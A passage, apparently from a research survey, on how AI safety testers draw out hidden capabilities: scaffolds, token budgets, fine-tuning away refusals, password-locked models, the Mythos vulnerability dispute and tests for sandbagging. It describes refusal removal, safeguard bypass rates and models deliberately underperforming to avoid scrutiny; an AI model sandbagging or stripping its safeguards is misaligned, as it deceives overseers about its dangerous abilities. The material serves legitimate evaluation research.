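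Hu and colleagues read failed runs on ProgramBench and found that some spent too long examining the original program, while others barely looked at it. In one run, the model examined the original only 3 times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the checks. With the fuller scaffold, it examined the original 45 times and passed 75%. In another run, examinations fell from 133 to 43, and the score rose from 25% to 68%. The original scores alone would not have shown that both failures were fixable.

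Evaluators can also get ideas for better prompts from transcripts. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, models that tested their program after the last change had roughly twice the odds of success. This is only a correlation, but telling the model to run a final test is easy to try.

### What still goes wrong

Many tests are now too easy for the best models. Anthropic left several biology tests out of its assessment of Mythos Preview because Claude Opus 4.5 had already *saturated* them, scoring so high that they could no longer distinguish it from a better model. Mythos Preview also passed the thresholds for top human performance on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks. Earlier models had failed on those tasks, which was evidence that they could not greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic now has to rely more on trends and staff opinion, which it admits are less objective. For hacking, the answer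 was to build harder exploit benchmarks.

Grading errors can hide an ability. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compared their models with others, including EuroVLM, which scored 15.8% on a multiple-choice test about diagrams. The grader accepted only a bare letter, but EuroVLM had answered in a sentence 74.6% of the time. A more tolerant grader scored the same answers at 64.3%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the grader crashed in 13 trials because two scaffolds had given the model a different version of some software than the grader used.

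A grader can work as intended but measure the wrong thing. Cheng and colleagues report two ExploitGym counts. The stricter one is a better measure of whether a model can exploit a given flaw. The larger one also includes break-ins through other flaws, and it is more relevant for judging danger because an attacker would not care which flaw worked.

Testers fix budgets to make results comparable, but this causes trouble when readers take the results for the most a model can do. Although AISI reports its cap clearly, others can easily repeat a time horizon of two hours without mentioning the cap. One remedy is to publish the whole curve of success against tokens, as AISI now recommends.

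Testers also run short of time and money. Hu and colleagues cut the limit on ProgramBench from 1,000 steps to 300 to save money, although some of the failures they studied came from running out of budget. Anthropic says that late in its work on Mythos Preview it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and that it is not confident it found them all. A company close to a release date has little time to repeat tests after such a discovery.

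### When to stop

Testers can always try another prompt, so they need a rule for when to stop. One rule is to match the effort of a plausible attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy of scaling its efforts to the resources of the attackers it is worried about. This is a sensible minimum, but attackers will be able to do more as tokens get cheaper and scaffolds improve. An attempt that only a government could afford this year may be affordable for a criminal next year.

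Another approach is to keep raising the budget until performance stops improving. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues treat performance as nearly flat when the success rate rises by less than 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate this from the last doubling of the budget, which must therefore add less than about 0.3 points.

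A reasonable rule is to first match the effort of a plausible attacker. Testers then stop only when a doubled budget, another round of attempts and a different scaffold all yield no success on any new task, and the transcripts show no fault they could fix.

This rule can still miss an important success. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 71 hacking tasks, for a total of 355 runs per model. One extra success would raise the score by 0.28 percentage points, which is small enough for the curve to count as flat. But that success could be the first working attack on an important target, so testers should look for newly solved tasks as well as changes in the average.

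A model's success rate can also stay flat as the token budget grows, then rise. Someone testing models on "The Last Ones" with 5, 10 and then 20 million tokens would have seen no complete attack and might have stopped there, but the first successes required 30 million. Counting how many of the 32 steps a model completes would help, because partial progress may appear at smaller budgets, but many tasks have no intermediate steps to count.

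Finally, the rule covers only the setups that somebody has tried. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports that a model left 16 of 33 Cybench hacking challenges unsolved after attempting them in four scaffolds. In a fifth scaffold, the model did worse overall than in some of the others but solved one of those 16. It had only one attempt per challenge in each scaffold, so it may have succeeded by luck rather than because of the new scaffold. Either way, someone who had stopped after four scaffolds would have recorded a failure on a challenge that the model could solve.

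## Fine-tuning a copy of the model to bring a capability out

When better prompts, better tools and larger budgets stop helping, testers can fine-tune a copy of the model on the task itself. Prompting may never overcome a model's strong tendency to refuse or give poor answers, but fine-tuning can, because it changes the model's parameters.

A little fine-tuning can more easily change how a model responds than what it knows. Suppose a model can write good programs but nearly always writes bad ones. Training it on a single good program might be enough to make it write good ones. One program contains too little to teach programming, so if the model then solves hundreds of unrelated problems, it must already have had most of the skill.

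Safeguards also differ in how much fine-tuning it takes to undo them. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a little fine-tuning can often undo protections that developers add after pretraining, such as refusals. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text often takes much more fine-tuning to undo, presumably because the model has to learn something new. AISI found that filtering worked on protein models, but that it would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

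### Training on demonstrations or on scores

In *supervised fine-tuning*, testers give the model tasks with good answers, called demonstrations, and adjust its parameters to make those answers more likely. Experts can write the demonstrations, or a stronger model can generate them. The training is fairly simple, so the main difficulty is getting answers that are good enough and that the model can imitate.

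Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts, but no example answers. It suits hacking better than practical virology, where results are slow to check. It also tends to need more computing power and expertise than training on example answers.

Both methods require access to the model's parameters or to a service that fine-tunes the model for customers. AISI points out that testers who only send inputs and read outputs cannot assess what a modified version could do. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but outside testers of a closed model depend on the developer. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on an unreleased variant of OpenAI's model without its biological safeguards. Such a variant solves the problem of refusals, but testers would still need OpenAI's cooperation to train it on a dangerous task.

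### The password-locked experiment

It is hard to measure how well fine-tuning brings out an ordinary model's abilities, because nobody knows their full extent. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building *password-locked models*, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

To make a password-locked model, researchers fine-tuned a model on example answers that came from a strong model when the prompt contained the password and from a much weaker model when it did not. The locked model learned to imitate both, so it did well with the password and badly without it. The researchers then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

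The score with the password shows how much capability fine-tuning could recover. Suppose a locked model solves 10% of problems without the password and 50% with it. If it solves 46% without the password after fine-tuning, the training has recovered 36 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 90%.

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability it doesn't normally show if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. The password is a reasonable prompt because it contains no information about how to solve the problems.

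The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, and critiques, in which the model had to explain what was wrong with some code. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. For programming, the researchers locked a DeepSeek coding model so that it imitated the far weaker Pythia-1B. The demonstrations for programming and mathematics came from GPT-4. The final test used separate problems, so a model could not succeed by memorising the demonstrations.

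#### How few demonstrations were enough

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance if the researchers trained on it many times. Training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer is only one choice from a list, which gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorise. With that many examples, it is also harder to rule out that the training taught the model something new.

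Fine-tuning brought the models close to their performance with the password on programming, mathematics and MMLU, but not on critiques, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. They think the locked model could not imitate the critique demonstrations well, because its hidden skill came from a different kind of training and had a different style.

Poor demonstrations also limited how much ability fine-tuning recovered. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, they ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their real ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous skills, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

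#### How unlocking spread

In another experiment, the researchers locked a model on several kinds of problem, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of only one, and the other abilities usually came back too. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, unlocked the rest of mathematics almost completely. Unlocking also spread between mathematics and programming, even when the two had different passwords, although the locks were weaker when each subject had its own password. Unlocking spread less reliably between the subjects in MMLU, and demonstrations from a subject that was not part of the original locking were not very effective.

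If real models behave the same way, testers could use harmless demonstrations to bring out a dangerous ability. This would be useful in virology, where writing realistic demonstrations of misuse would itself be hazardous. But the mixed results on MMLU suggest this method would not always work, particularly if the model underperformed only on specific subjects.

#### How reinforcement learning fared

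Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models using only a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They could not get PPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, to work properly, so they relied mainly on simpler methods. In one, *expert iteration*, the model attempted 640 problems and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers. They repeated this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 attempts. Another method trained the model on pairs of its own answers to favour the correct one.

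Training methods that reward correct answers recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and critiques when the password-locked model already gave correct answers sometimes. They did worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solves so few of the problems that there were few correct answers to reward. They failed completely on a model that had learned to produce random text without the password. Training first on demonstrations of middling quality and then using reinforcement learning often gave good results in fewer steps.

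Reinforcement learning may work less well on real models than it did here. The researchers had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one before using it for locking, so even the weak answers contained some traces of good ones. The answers of a model with a real hidden ability might contain no such traces.

#### Stronger locks

The researchers had added the locks by fine-tuning, which may be why more fine-tuning could remove them. They tested this with tiny models that apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models trained with the lock from the start could also be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many demonstrations as for models locked afterwards.

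A year later, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues tested a way of hiding a capability that is harder to undo. They adapted circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing, instead of training the model to imitate a weaker one. Good prompts could still bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could do so on programming tasks. The researchers therefore recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access it requires.

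In both studies, the researchers knew there was an ability to find, whereas testers of real models don't know whether there is one. Greenblatt and colleagues had also specially trained their models in the skills they then hid, so they warn that a real ability may be harder to unlock. Their results don't cover models that developers design to resist fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

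In 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to decide whether it could safely release the parameters of its model gpt-oss-120b. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of the risk from a model that anyone can retrain, so OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, which few real attackers could match.

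The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero while its general scores stayed about the same. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and to answer questions from a range of public and internal datasets. They added exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols because early results showed this was the model's weakest area compared with human experts.

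#### What the training brought out

Biology scores rose substantially, but mostly because the model stopped refusing and made better use of the browser. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat an approximate expert score of 20%. Testing only the released model on these questions would have missed the ability entirely. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* uses the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards.

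Even with the extra exercises, the fine-tuned model was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights had not been released, on a test of practical know-how, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On further tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3–5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

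Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking performance. After training on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, the model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every version failed every attempt unless it received hints. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions did not help either, and none of the other methods added more than four percentage points.

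Several factors help explain the difference between the two fields. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Browsing was rarely useful, and even after training the model did not try it on 74% of the challenges. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work through long tasks, so a short period of hacking practice was unlikely to fix these problems.

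Fine-tuning on a few good solutions from a stronger model greatly improved the password-locked models but did not improve gpt-oss. This suggests that gpt-oss was already showing most of the hacking skill it had.

#### What the test could have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out the model's full capability. Their dataset was fairly small and included no attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds, although other studies had found that better ones help. Repeated attempts would also have raised the success rate. They estimate that with 367 attempts at each professional challenge, the model would solve 75% of the challenges at least once. An attacker searching open-source code on a private computer could fail that many times without being noticed, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection.

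Missing knowledge is another possible weakness. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's pretraining text and roughly halved some of the other biology data. The halving seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. But the researchers did not restore the filtered material, and they say doing so might have improved the model more than reinforcement learning did.

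OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's safety advisers accepted the results.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI says it adopted. For example, METR asked OpenAI to separate refusals from real failures, and to train the model on tasks more like ProtocolQA, the main test of how well models find errors in protocols. The review also led OpenAI to correct a version of ProtocolQA that had made models look better than they were.

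ProtocolQA mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on OpenAI's three other biology tests. If o3 was below the "High" level, its ProtocolQA score appeared to be an important part of the reason. METR asked what results would put a model at that level. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment and has preset internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see many of the scores but cannot check how OpenAI used them to reach its verdict.

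METR's review was also narrow. It covered only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources, such as those who might start from a version that a biology company had already retrained extensively and released. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve what METR published.

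### Open-weight models in 2026

The AI company Thinking Machines ran a comparable test on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study of the models' worst-case capabilities, alongside internal tests and reviews by four outside organisations. According to its model card, *Inkling-NVFP4*, the company also tested versions with refusals suppressed to estimate hidden ability in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

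Thinking Machines staged the release of its next model. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could at first fine-tune the model only through the company's own service, and the parameters were to follow after outside safety testing. This order is sensible because a company can withdraw a service but cannot recall parameters people have already downloaded.

Both OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied partly on comparisons with models that were already public. This is a reasonable way to judge the effect of a single release, but the standard gets looser as public models become more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of releases could reach a high level of risk even if no single release made a large difference.

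Open models have since become much better at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but a US government centre also published an assessment of the model's hacking ability the same month. A developer that compared a new model only with GLM-5.3 could now conclude that releasing a very capable hacking model added little risk.

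### When there is nothing to imitate or reward

Fine-tuning is least dependable for abilities beyond those of human experts. Greenblatt and colleagues could train much weaker models on good answers from GPT-4, but testers of the strongest model have no stronger model to copy from, and experts cannot demonstrate something they cannot do. Mythos Preview's attack on Chrome's V8 engine followed a plan that two specialists had dismissed as too complex, so they probably would not have written it out as a training example. Weaker demonstrations may help, but the Llama 7B results show that they can also leave a model performing far below its real ability.

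Reinforcement learning avoids this problem if someone can recognise a success, but the model has to succeed occasionally before training can reward it. If a model succeeds about once in 100 attempts, a round of expert iteration with 640 attempts would produce about six successes. At one in 10,000, a round has about a 6% chance of producing any, and at one in a million, even 32,000 attempts have about a 3% chance. A single success might not help much, because the other 63 answers in that round's training set would be wrong.

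Testers can improve the odds by starting with easier tasks or giving credit for partial progress. They could, for example, reward each step towards a full exploit that ExploitBench already checks. In the password-locked experiments, graded scores made training somewhat faster but did not change the overall results. Partial credit is harder to give in biology, where a protocol may look plausible at every step and still fail.

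These problems are worst when experts lack an ability themselves and its results are hard to check. There are then no demonstrations to train on, and a score may reward answers that only look good. A model that deliberately never succeeded would cause a similar problem for reinforcement learning, even on tasks that are easy to score.

Developers also don't always use fine-tuning where they could. Anthropic notes in the system card for Mythos Preview that it did not try fine-tuning-based elicitation for certain tests of the model's ability to act without being noticed. If the model failed any of those tests, a fine-tuned copy might still have succeeded.

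## Telling a hidden capability from one the tester supplied

Testers can miss an ability if they give a model too little help, but if they give it too much, they can credit the model with something that came from their own hints, scaffold or training examples. In the extreme case, a tester pastes a working exploit into the prompt, the model repeats it, and the test records a success even though the model has only shown that it can copy.

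This mistake was central to a dispute in April 2026, after Anthropic published details of several flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Two security companies, AISLE and Semgrep, tested whether other models could also find them. Success by small, freely available models would show that much of the skill that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview was already widespread, but it would be much weaker evidence if the models had to be shown where to look. Both companies sell tools for finding software flaws, so neither is neutral.

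### From a whole program to a single function

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the original search. The model received a program with its source code and a short request to find a vulnerability, and it could run the program to test its ideas. Each copy of the model focused on one file, and Anthropic started with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. Anthropic made about a thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD for under $20,000.

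Most of the dispute concerned two flaws. The flaw in the operating system FreeBSD is a simple buffer overflow, caused by a missing check on the length of data from the network. The one in OpenBSD is subtler. An attacker can crash the machine by sending a number so far outside the expected range that the system's comparisons produce contradictory results.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, reports giving eight small or cheap models only the flawed FreeBSD function. He told them in the prompt that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length comes from the incoming message. With a single request and no tools, all eight models found the overflow. For the OpenBSD flaw, he suggested in the prompt that they consider how numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw, but only one model reconstructed the whole flaw.

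A follow-up question about exploiting the FreeBSD flaw shows how easily a tester can supply the answer. The prompt stated that two of the system's usual defences would not stop this overflow, yet Fort credits every model with correctly identifying this. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* then described the models as "working out why the operating system's main protections don't apply here".

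In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep tested how much the narrowing mattered. It gave five models, three of them leading commercial ones, the whole file that contained each flaw and then only the relevant function, running each model eight times in each condition. The models named the right FreeBSD function as their main finding in 2 of 40 runs with the whole file and in about 35 of 40 with the function alone.

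That comparison exaggerates the change, because a model that sees only one function can hardly name the wrong one. Semgrep also recorded whether the models explained a particular detail of how the overflow works, and the difference was still large. They did so in 2 runs with the whole file and about 25 with the function alone. For OpenBSD, the models led with the right function in 1 of 40 whole-file runs. Given the function alone, they identified at least one of the flaw's three parts in 32 runs but all three in only 4, and in one of those the model concluded that the code was safe.

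Semgrep's whole-file test probably understates what the models could do. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in 7 of its 8 runs, but listed a different suspicion first. An attacker who checked every suggestion would still have found the flaw. Eight runs is also a small sample compared with Anthropic's thousand. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Opus 4.6 used a different scaffold and found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, although it had missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs.

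A university experiment gave models whole files to search but still told them which file contained the flaw. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, used six flaws linked to Mythos Preview and gave each model three attempts per flaw, with tools for reading the code. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. (The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to the much older Opus 4.) Kimi K2 had recognised the FreeBSD overflow in AISLE's test, but when given whole files it suggested other problems nearby and never the right one.

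### What a flag is worth

Soon after Fort published the results, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12. The most common argument for the nonexistent flaw was that the length could be negative, but the program stores the length as a type that cannot hold negative numbers.

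A program that printed "vulnerable" in response to everything would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the flawed code. To see how much the models' flags are worth, suppose that one function in 1,000 has a flaw and that the models flag other functions as often as they flagged the repaired one:

P(flawed | flagged) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.667 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0015

In a program with 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, the models would flag that one and about 666 sound ones. A flag would be right about 0.15% of the time, only slightly better than the 0.1% chance of picking the flawed function at random. For half of the flags to be right, the models could falsely flag only about one sound function in 1,000.

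The real figure may be better, because a repaired function differs from the flawed version by a single check, which makes it an unusually hard case. An ordinary function might draw fewer false alarms. Results also varied by model. GPT-OSS-120b never flagged the repaired code in its three runs, while three other models always did. But by the formula for repeated attempts, three runs without a false alarm are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 63%.

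The wording of the request also matters. Fort suspects that the prompt pushed the models toward finding problems, and Cloudflare, which has used Mythos Preview on its own software, reports that models asked to find bugs will produce some whether or not the code has any. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different accounts of, for example, who had written it or what the review was for. These changes affected how readily the models flagged code, but correct detections and false alarms rose or fell by nearly the same amount. Models that switched their answer to "vulnerable" often could not point to the actual flaw.

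The same standard applies to Anthropic. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that nobody can tell whether the showcased flaws are representative without knowing how many false alarms Mythos Preview raised before anyone filtered its output. (Bruce Schneier reportedly advises AISLE.) Anthropic can partly answer this for flaws that corrupt a program's memory, because an automatic tool can confirm that the program misbehaves. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 such bugs Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real.

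### Can the scaffold do the narrowing?

Fort replied to the critics that a good scaffold would narrow the search by giving the small models one manageable piece of an operating system at a time and filtering their answers. This is a reasonable defence, since Anthropic's own scaffold ranked files and checked findings. But the first AISLE test did not show that a scaffold could pick out the right function, because Fort had picked it out using Anthropic's announcement.

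Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scaffold that AISLE then built to test the idea. A cheap model first writes a briefing on a file, including details such as where outside data enters it. The scaffold then prompts for flaws, giving worked examples of common ones, and puts the findings through several rounds of sceptical review. Given the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only 1 of 18. Three of the models were also in the earlier test, so their results are easier to compare.

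| Model | Function alone: flawed version flagged | Function alone: repaired version flagged | Whole file with scaffold: flaw reported | Whole file with scaffold: flaw reported after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The scaffold seems to have made GPT-OSS-20b much better at telling the flawed file from the repaired one, though three runs per cell are only weak evidence. The count for the repaired file also covers only this flaw, so it leaves out any false alarms about the rest of the file.

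Those other alarms were the main problem. When AISLE scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, hundreds of findings passed the scaffold's review. AISLE used coding assistants to help examine the 30–40 findings with the highest confidence scores. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer has confirmed at least one. Nobody knew about these bugs beforehand, so they are better evidence than any rediscovery. But people and other AI tools picked out the real ones, so the small model did not find them alone.

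An outside rerun, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, produced similar false positives. clearbluejar, a blogger who sells courses on this kind of work, used AISLE's scaffold on about 50 FreeBSD files. One model, Gemma 4 31B, produced 30 findings that the scaffold marked as valid. Only one was real, and it was not the famous flaw. But the model found the famous flaw in all 17 further scans of the file that contains it, so the original miss was bad luck. Adding a filter that checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw cut the 30 findings to 5. clearbluejar wrote the filter after reading those 30 findings, however, so it needs a test on other code.

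AISLE's original test shows that small models can recognise a simple overflow once somebody has isolated the function that contains it. Semgrep's test shows that isolating that function is a large part of the work of finding the flaw. The scaffold test shows that software can do some of that work for the FreeBSD flaw, but Fort reports no such result for the harder OpenBSD one. None of these tests shows that small models match Mythos Preview, because nobody asked the small models to build a working exploit or ran Mythos Preview under the same conditions.

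The dispute also suggests judging help by whether an attacker would have it. An attacker can get a scaffold that breaks any program into pieces, and AISLE has published its own for anyone to use, so a capability that depends on one is still dangerous. But someone looking for new flaws would not have a hint that the tester could write only by knowing the answer.

### Controls for prompts and scaffolds

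In many kinds of tests, testers can use a version of the task with the danger removed as a control, like the repaired FreeBSD function. In virology, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory protocols could include some protocols without errors. A model that has the skill should treat the two versions differently, and for the right reason. *Beyond True or False* (2026) found that 30.3% of models' correct verdicts on code rested on incorrect reasoning. It also found that models reasoned correctly about both the flawed and the repaired version in fewer than 30% of cases.

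Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) tests models on flaws in which a program hands over a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. The testers repaired the flaws that models had found, renamed everything in the code, and added safe code that looked similar. All six systems stopped reporting the flaws after the repair and hardly ever flagged the safe code. Semgrep concludes that the models were reasoning rather than matching patterns.

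That conclusion is too strong. The models found this flaw in the code for downloading files, where textbooks often illustrate it, but missed it in the code for documents and prompts. All five standalone models missed 19 of the 27 real flaws. A model that had learned only the textbook case would also pass the repair test, because that test covers only the flaws the model finds.

Testers can also vary how much help the model gets. *CyberGym* (2025) has four levels of help. At level 0 the model gets only the flawed program's source code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 adds the output from a crash, and level 3 adds the repair. Mythos Preview scored 83% at level 1, so its score does not measure how well it discovers unknown flaws. *ExploitGym* (2026) lets testers give or withhold each kind of information separately, so they can see which hint made the difference.

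*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls level 1 the most realistic, because a developer often has a bug report but no crash to work from. The realistic level for an attacker depends on the attack. It is level 0 when the attacker is looking for unknown flaws and has only the code, and level 3 when the attacker also has the fix from a new security update and targets people who haven't installed it.

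A false hint can help show whether a model checks what it reads. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gave models flawed and repaired functions with notes from a program-analysis tool, some of them fabricated. True notes raised accuracy by only 0.02. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, often because the model looked for the check and found it. But false assurances that a missing check was present reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. So a model doesn't automatically agree with a specific warning, and a reassuring hint can hide a skill the model has.

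The answer may also already be in the model's training data. Testers can guard against this by using tasks newer than that data, ideally flaws that nobody knew about. Such tasks do not stay new for long. The training data for Opus 5 run to May 2026, a month after Anthropic described the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, so neither flaw is a clean test for that model. Agents with internet access can also look for help online. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes agents that realised they were taking a test and searched for its specification. Even a new task can closely resemble an old one, as the file-download flaws did.

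Finally, testers can give the same help to a person without the skill or to a weaker model. If a programmer with no security experience also finds the overflow in the isolated function, recognising it there is weak evidence of hacking ability. Neither AISLE nor Semgrep reports trying this with people, but AISLE's original test included a model that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. Fort takes that model's success as evidence that the skill is widespread, but it may equally show that the hints made the task too easy to tell models apart. The false alarms on the repaired code favour the second explanation, at least for the models that flagged both versions.

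### Did fine-tuning reveal the skill or teach it?

Fine-tuning makes it even harder to tell a hidden capability from one the tester supplied, because it changes the model itself. If a tester trains a copy of the model on 500 working exploits and the copy can then write exploits, the training may have uncovered a hidden skill or created a new one.

The number of examples a model needs before it shows a skill is one clue to whether it already had that skill. A skill that appears after a handful was probably there already, while slow improvement over thousands looks more like learning. This can mislead, since models in the password-locked experiments needed a few hundred examples to answer multiple-choice questions well, although they certainly had the knowledge.

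A better check is to use the same examples to train a comparison model that lacks the skill. Suppose the tested model improves from 10% to 60% on a set of exploit tasks, while the comparison model improves from 10% to 15%. The examples alone seem to account for about 5 percentage points, which leaves 45 that depend on something the tested model already had. If the comparison model had reached 55%, the examples would account for nearly all of the improvement. OpenAI made this kind of comparison between Codex and a model that had not started from GPT-3.

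The tester also needs tasks that the examples did not cover. For example, they might train a model on overflows in image software and test it on a different kind of flaw in a network program. If the model improves on the new task, it has probably done more than memorise the method in the examples. A failure to improve is harder to interpret, because unlocking one subject in the password-locked models did not always unlock the others.

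The comparison model is the weakest part of this method, because someone has to establish that it lacks the skill, and a failed test can't do that when models sometimes fail tests of skills they have. Developers could pretrain a model without the relevant material, but this is expensive, and related text may teach the skill anyway. The two models also have to be equally good at learning. A stronger model may gain more from the same 20 examples because it learns faster, so the 45 points in the invented case could reflect either faster learning or a hidden capability.

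Some cases may have no clear answer. A model might already be able to carry out nine of the ten steps in an attack and learn the tenth from the tester's examples. A report that describes what the model did alone, what the examples contained and what the model could do afterwards is more informative than one that calls the whole attack hidden or taught.

How much the distinction matters depends on who can train the model. If training on 20 public examples turns an open-weight model into a capable attacker, the model is dangerous whether the skill was already there or came from the examples, because anyone can repeat the training. If the model is closed and users cannot fine-tune it, they might still draw out a skill it already had with a better prompt, but they cannot reach one that came from the examples.

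## Models that hold back, and blind tests of the testers

The methods so far assume that a model will do its best once testers have removed its refusals, given it suitable tools and perhaps trained it on a few good answers. This assumption fails if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. Anthropic is concerned that a model might recognise a safety test and sandbag to avoid the closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards that a high score would bring. Researchers have shown that people can make models sandbag, and in a few experiments models did so without being told to.

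Sandbagging is harder to spot than refusal, because a sandbagging model's wrong answers can look just like a weak model's. The two models differ only in whether they could have given the right answer, which is what the tester is trying to find out. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is relative to a capability that may be unknown. Developers know roughly how good a model should be at its target skill, because they followed its progress in training. They have no such expectation for a side capability, so a low score may not surprise them.

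### Signs in the answers

Forensic psychologists test people who may be faking an impairment by checking whether they score worse than chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this test to language models. A model that knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions right by guessing, and would get 10 or fewer right less than once in 1,000 tests. A model that scores this low is probably recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

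The test works only if the model avoids right answers, but when told to underperform, the small models in the study instead favoured certain positions in the list of options. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama 3 8B chose option E or F 58% of the time. A preference like this could be a warning sign even when the score looks ordinary. But this was a small model following a blunt instruction, and a model that convincingly imitated a weaker one would probably spread its answers as the weaker one does.

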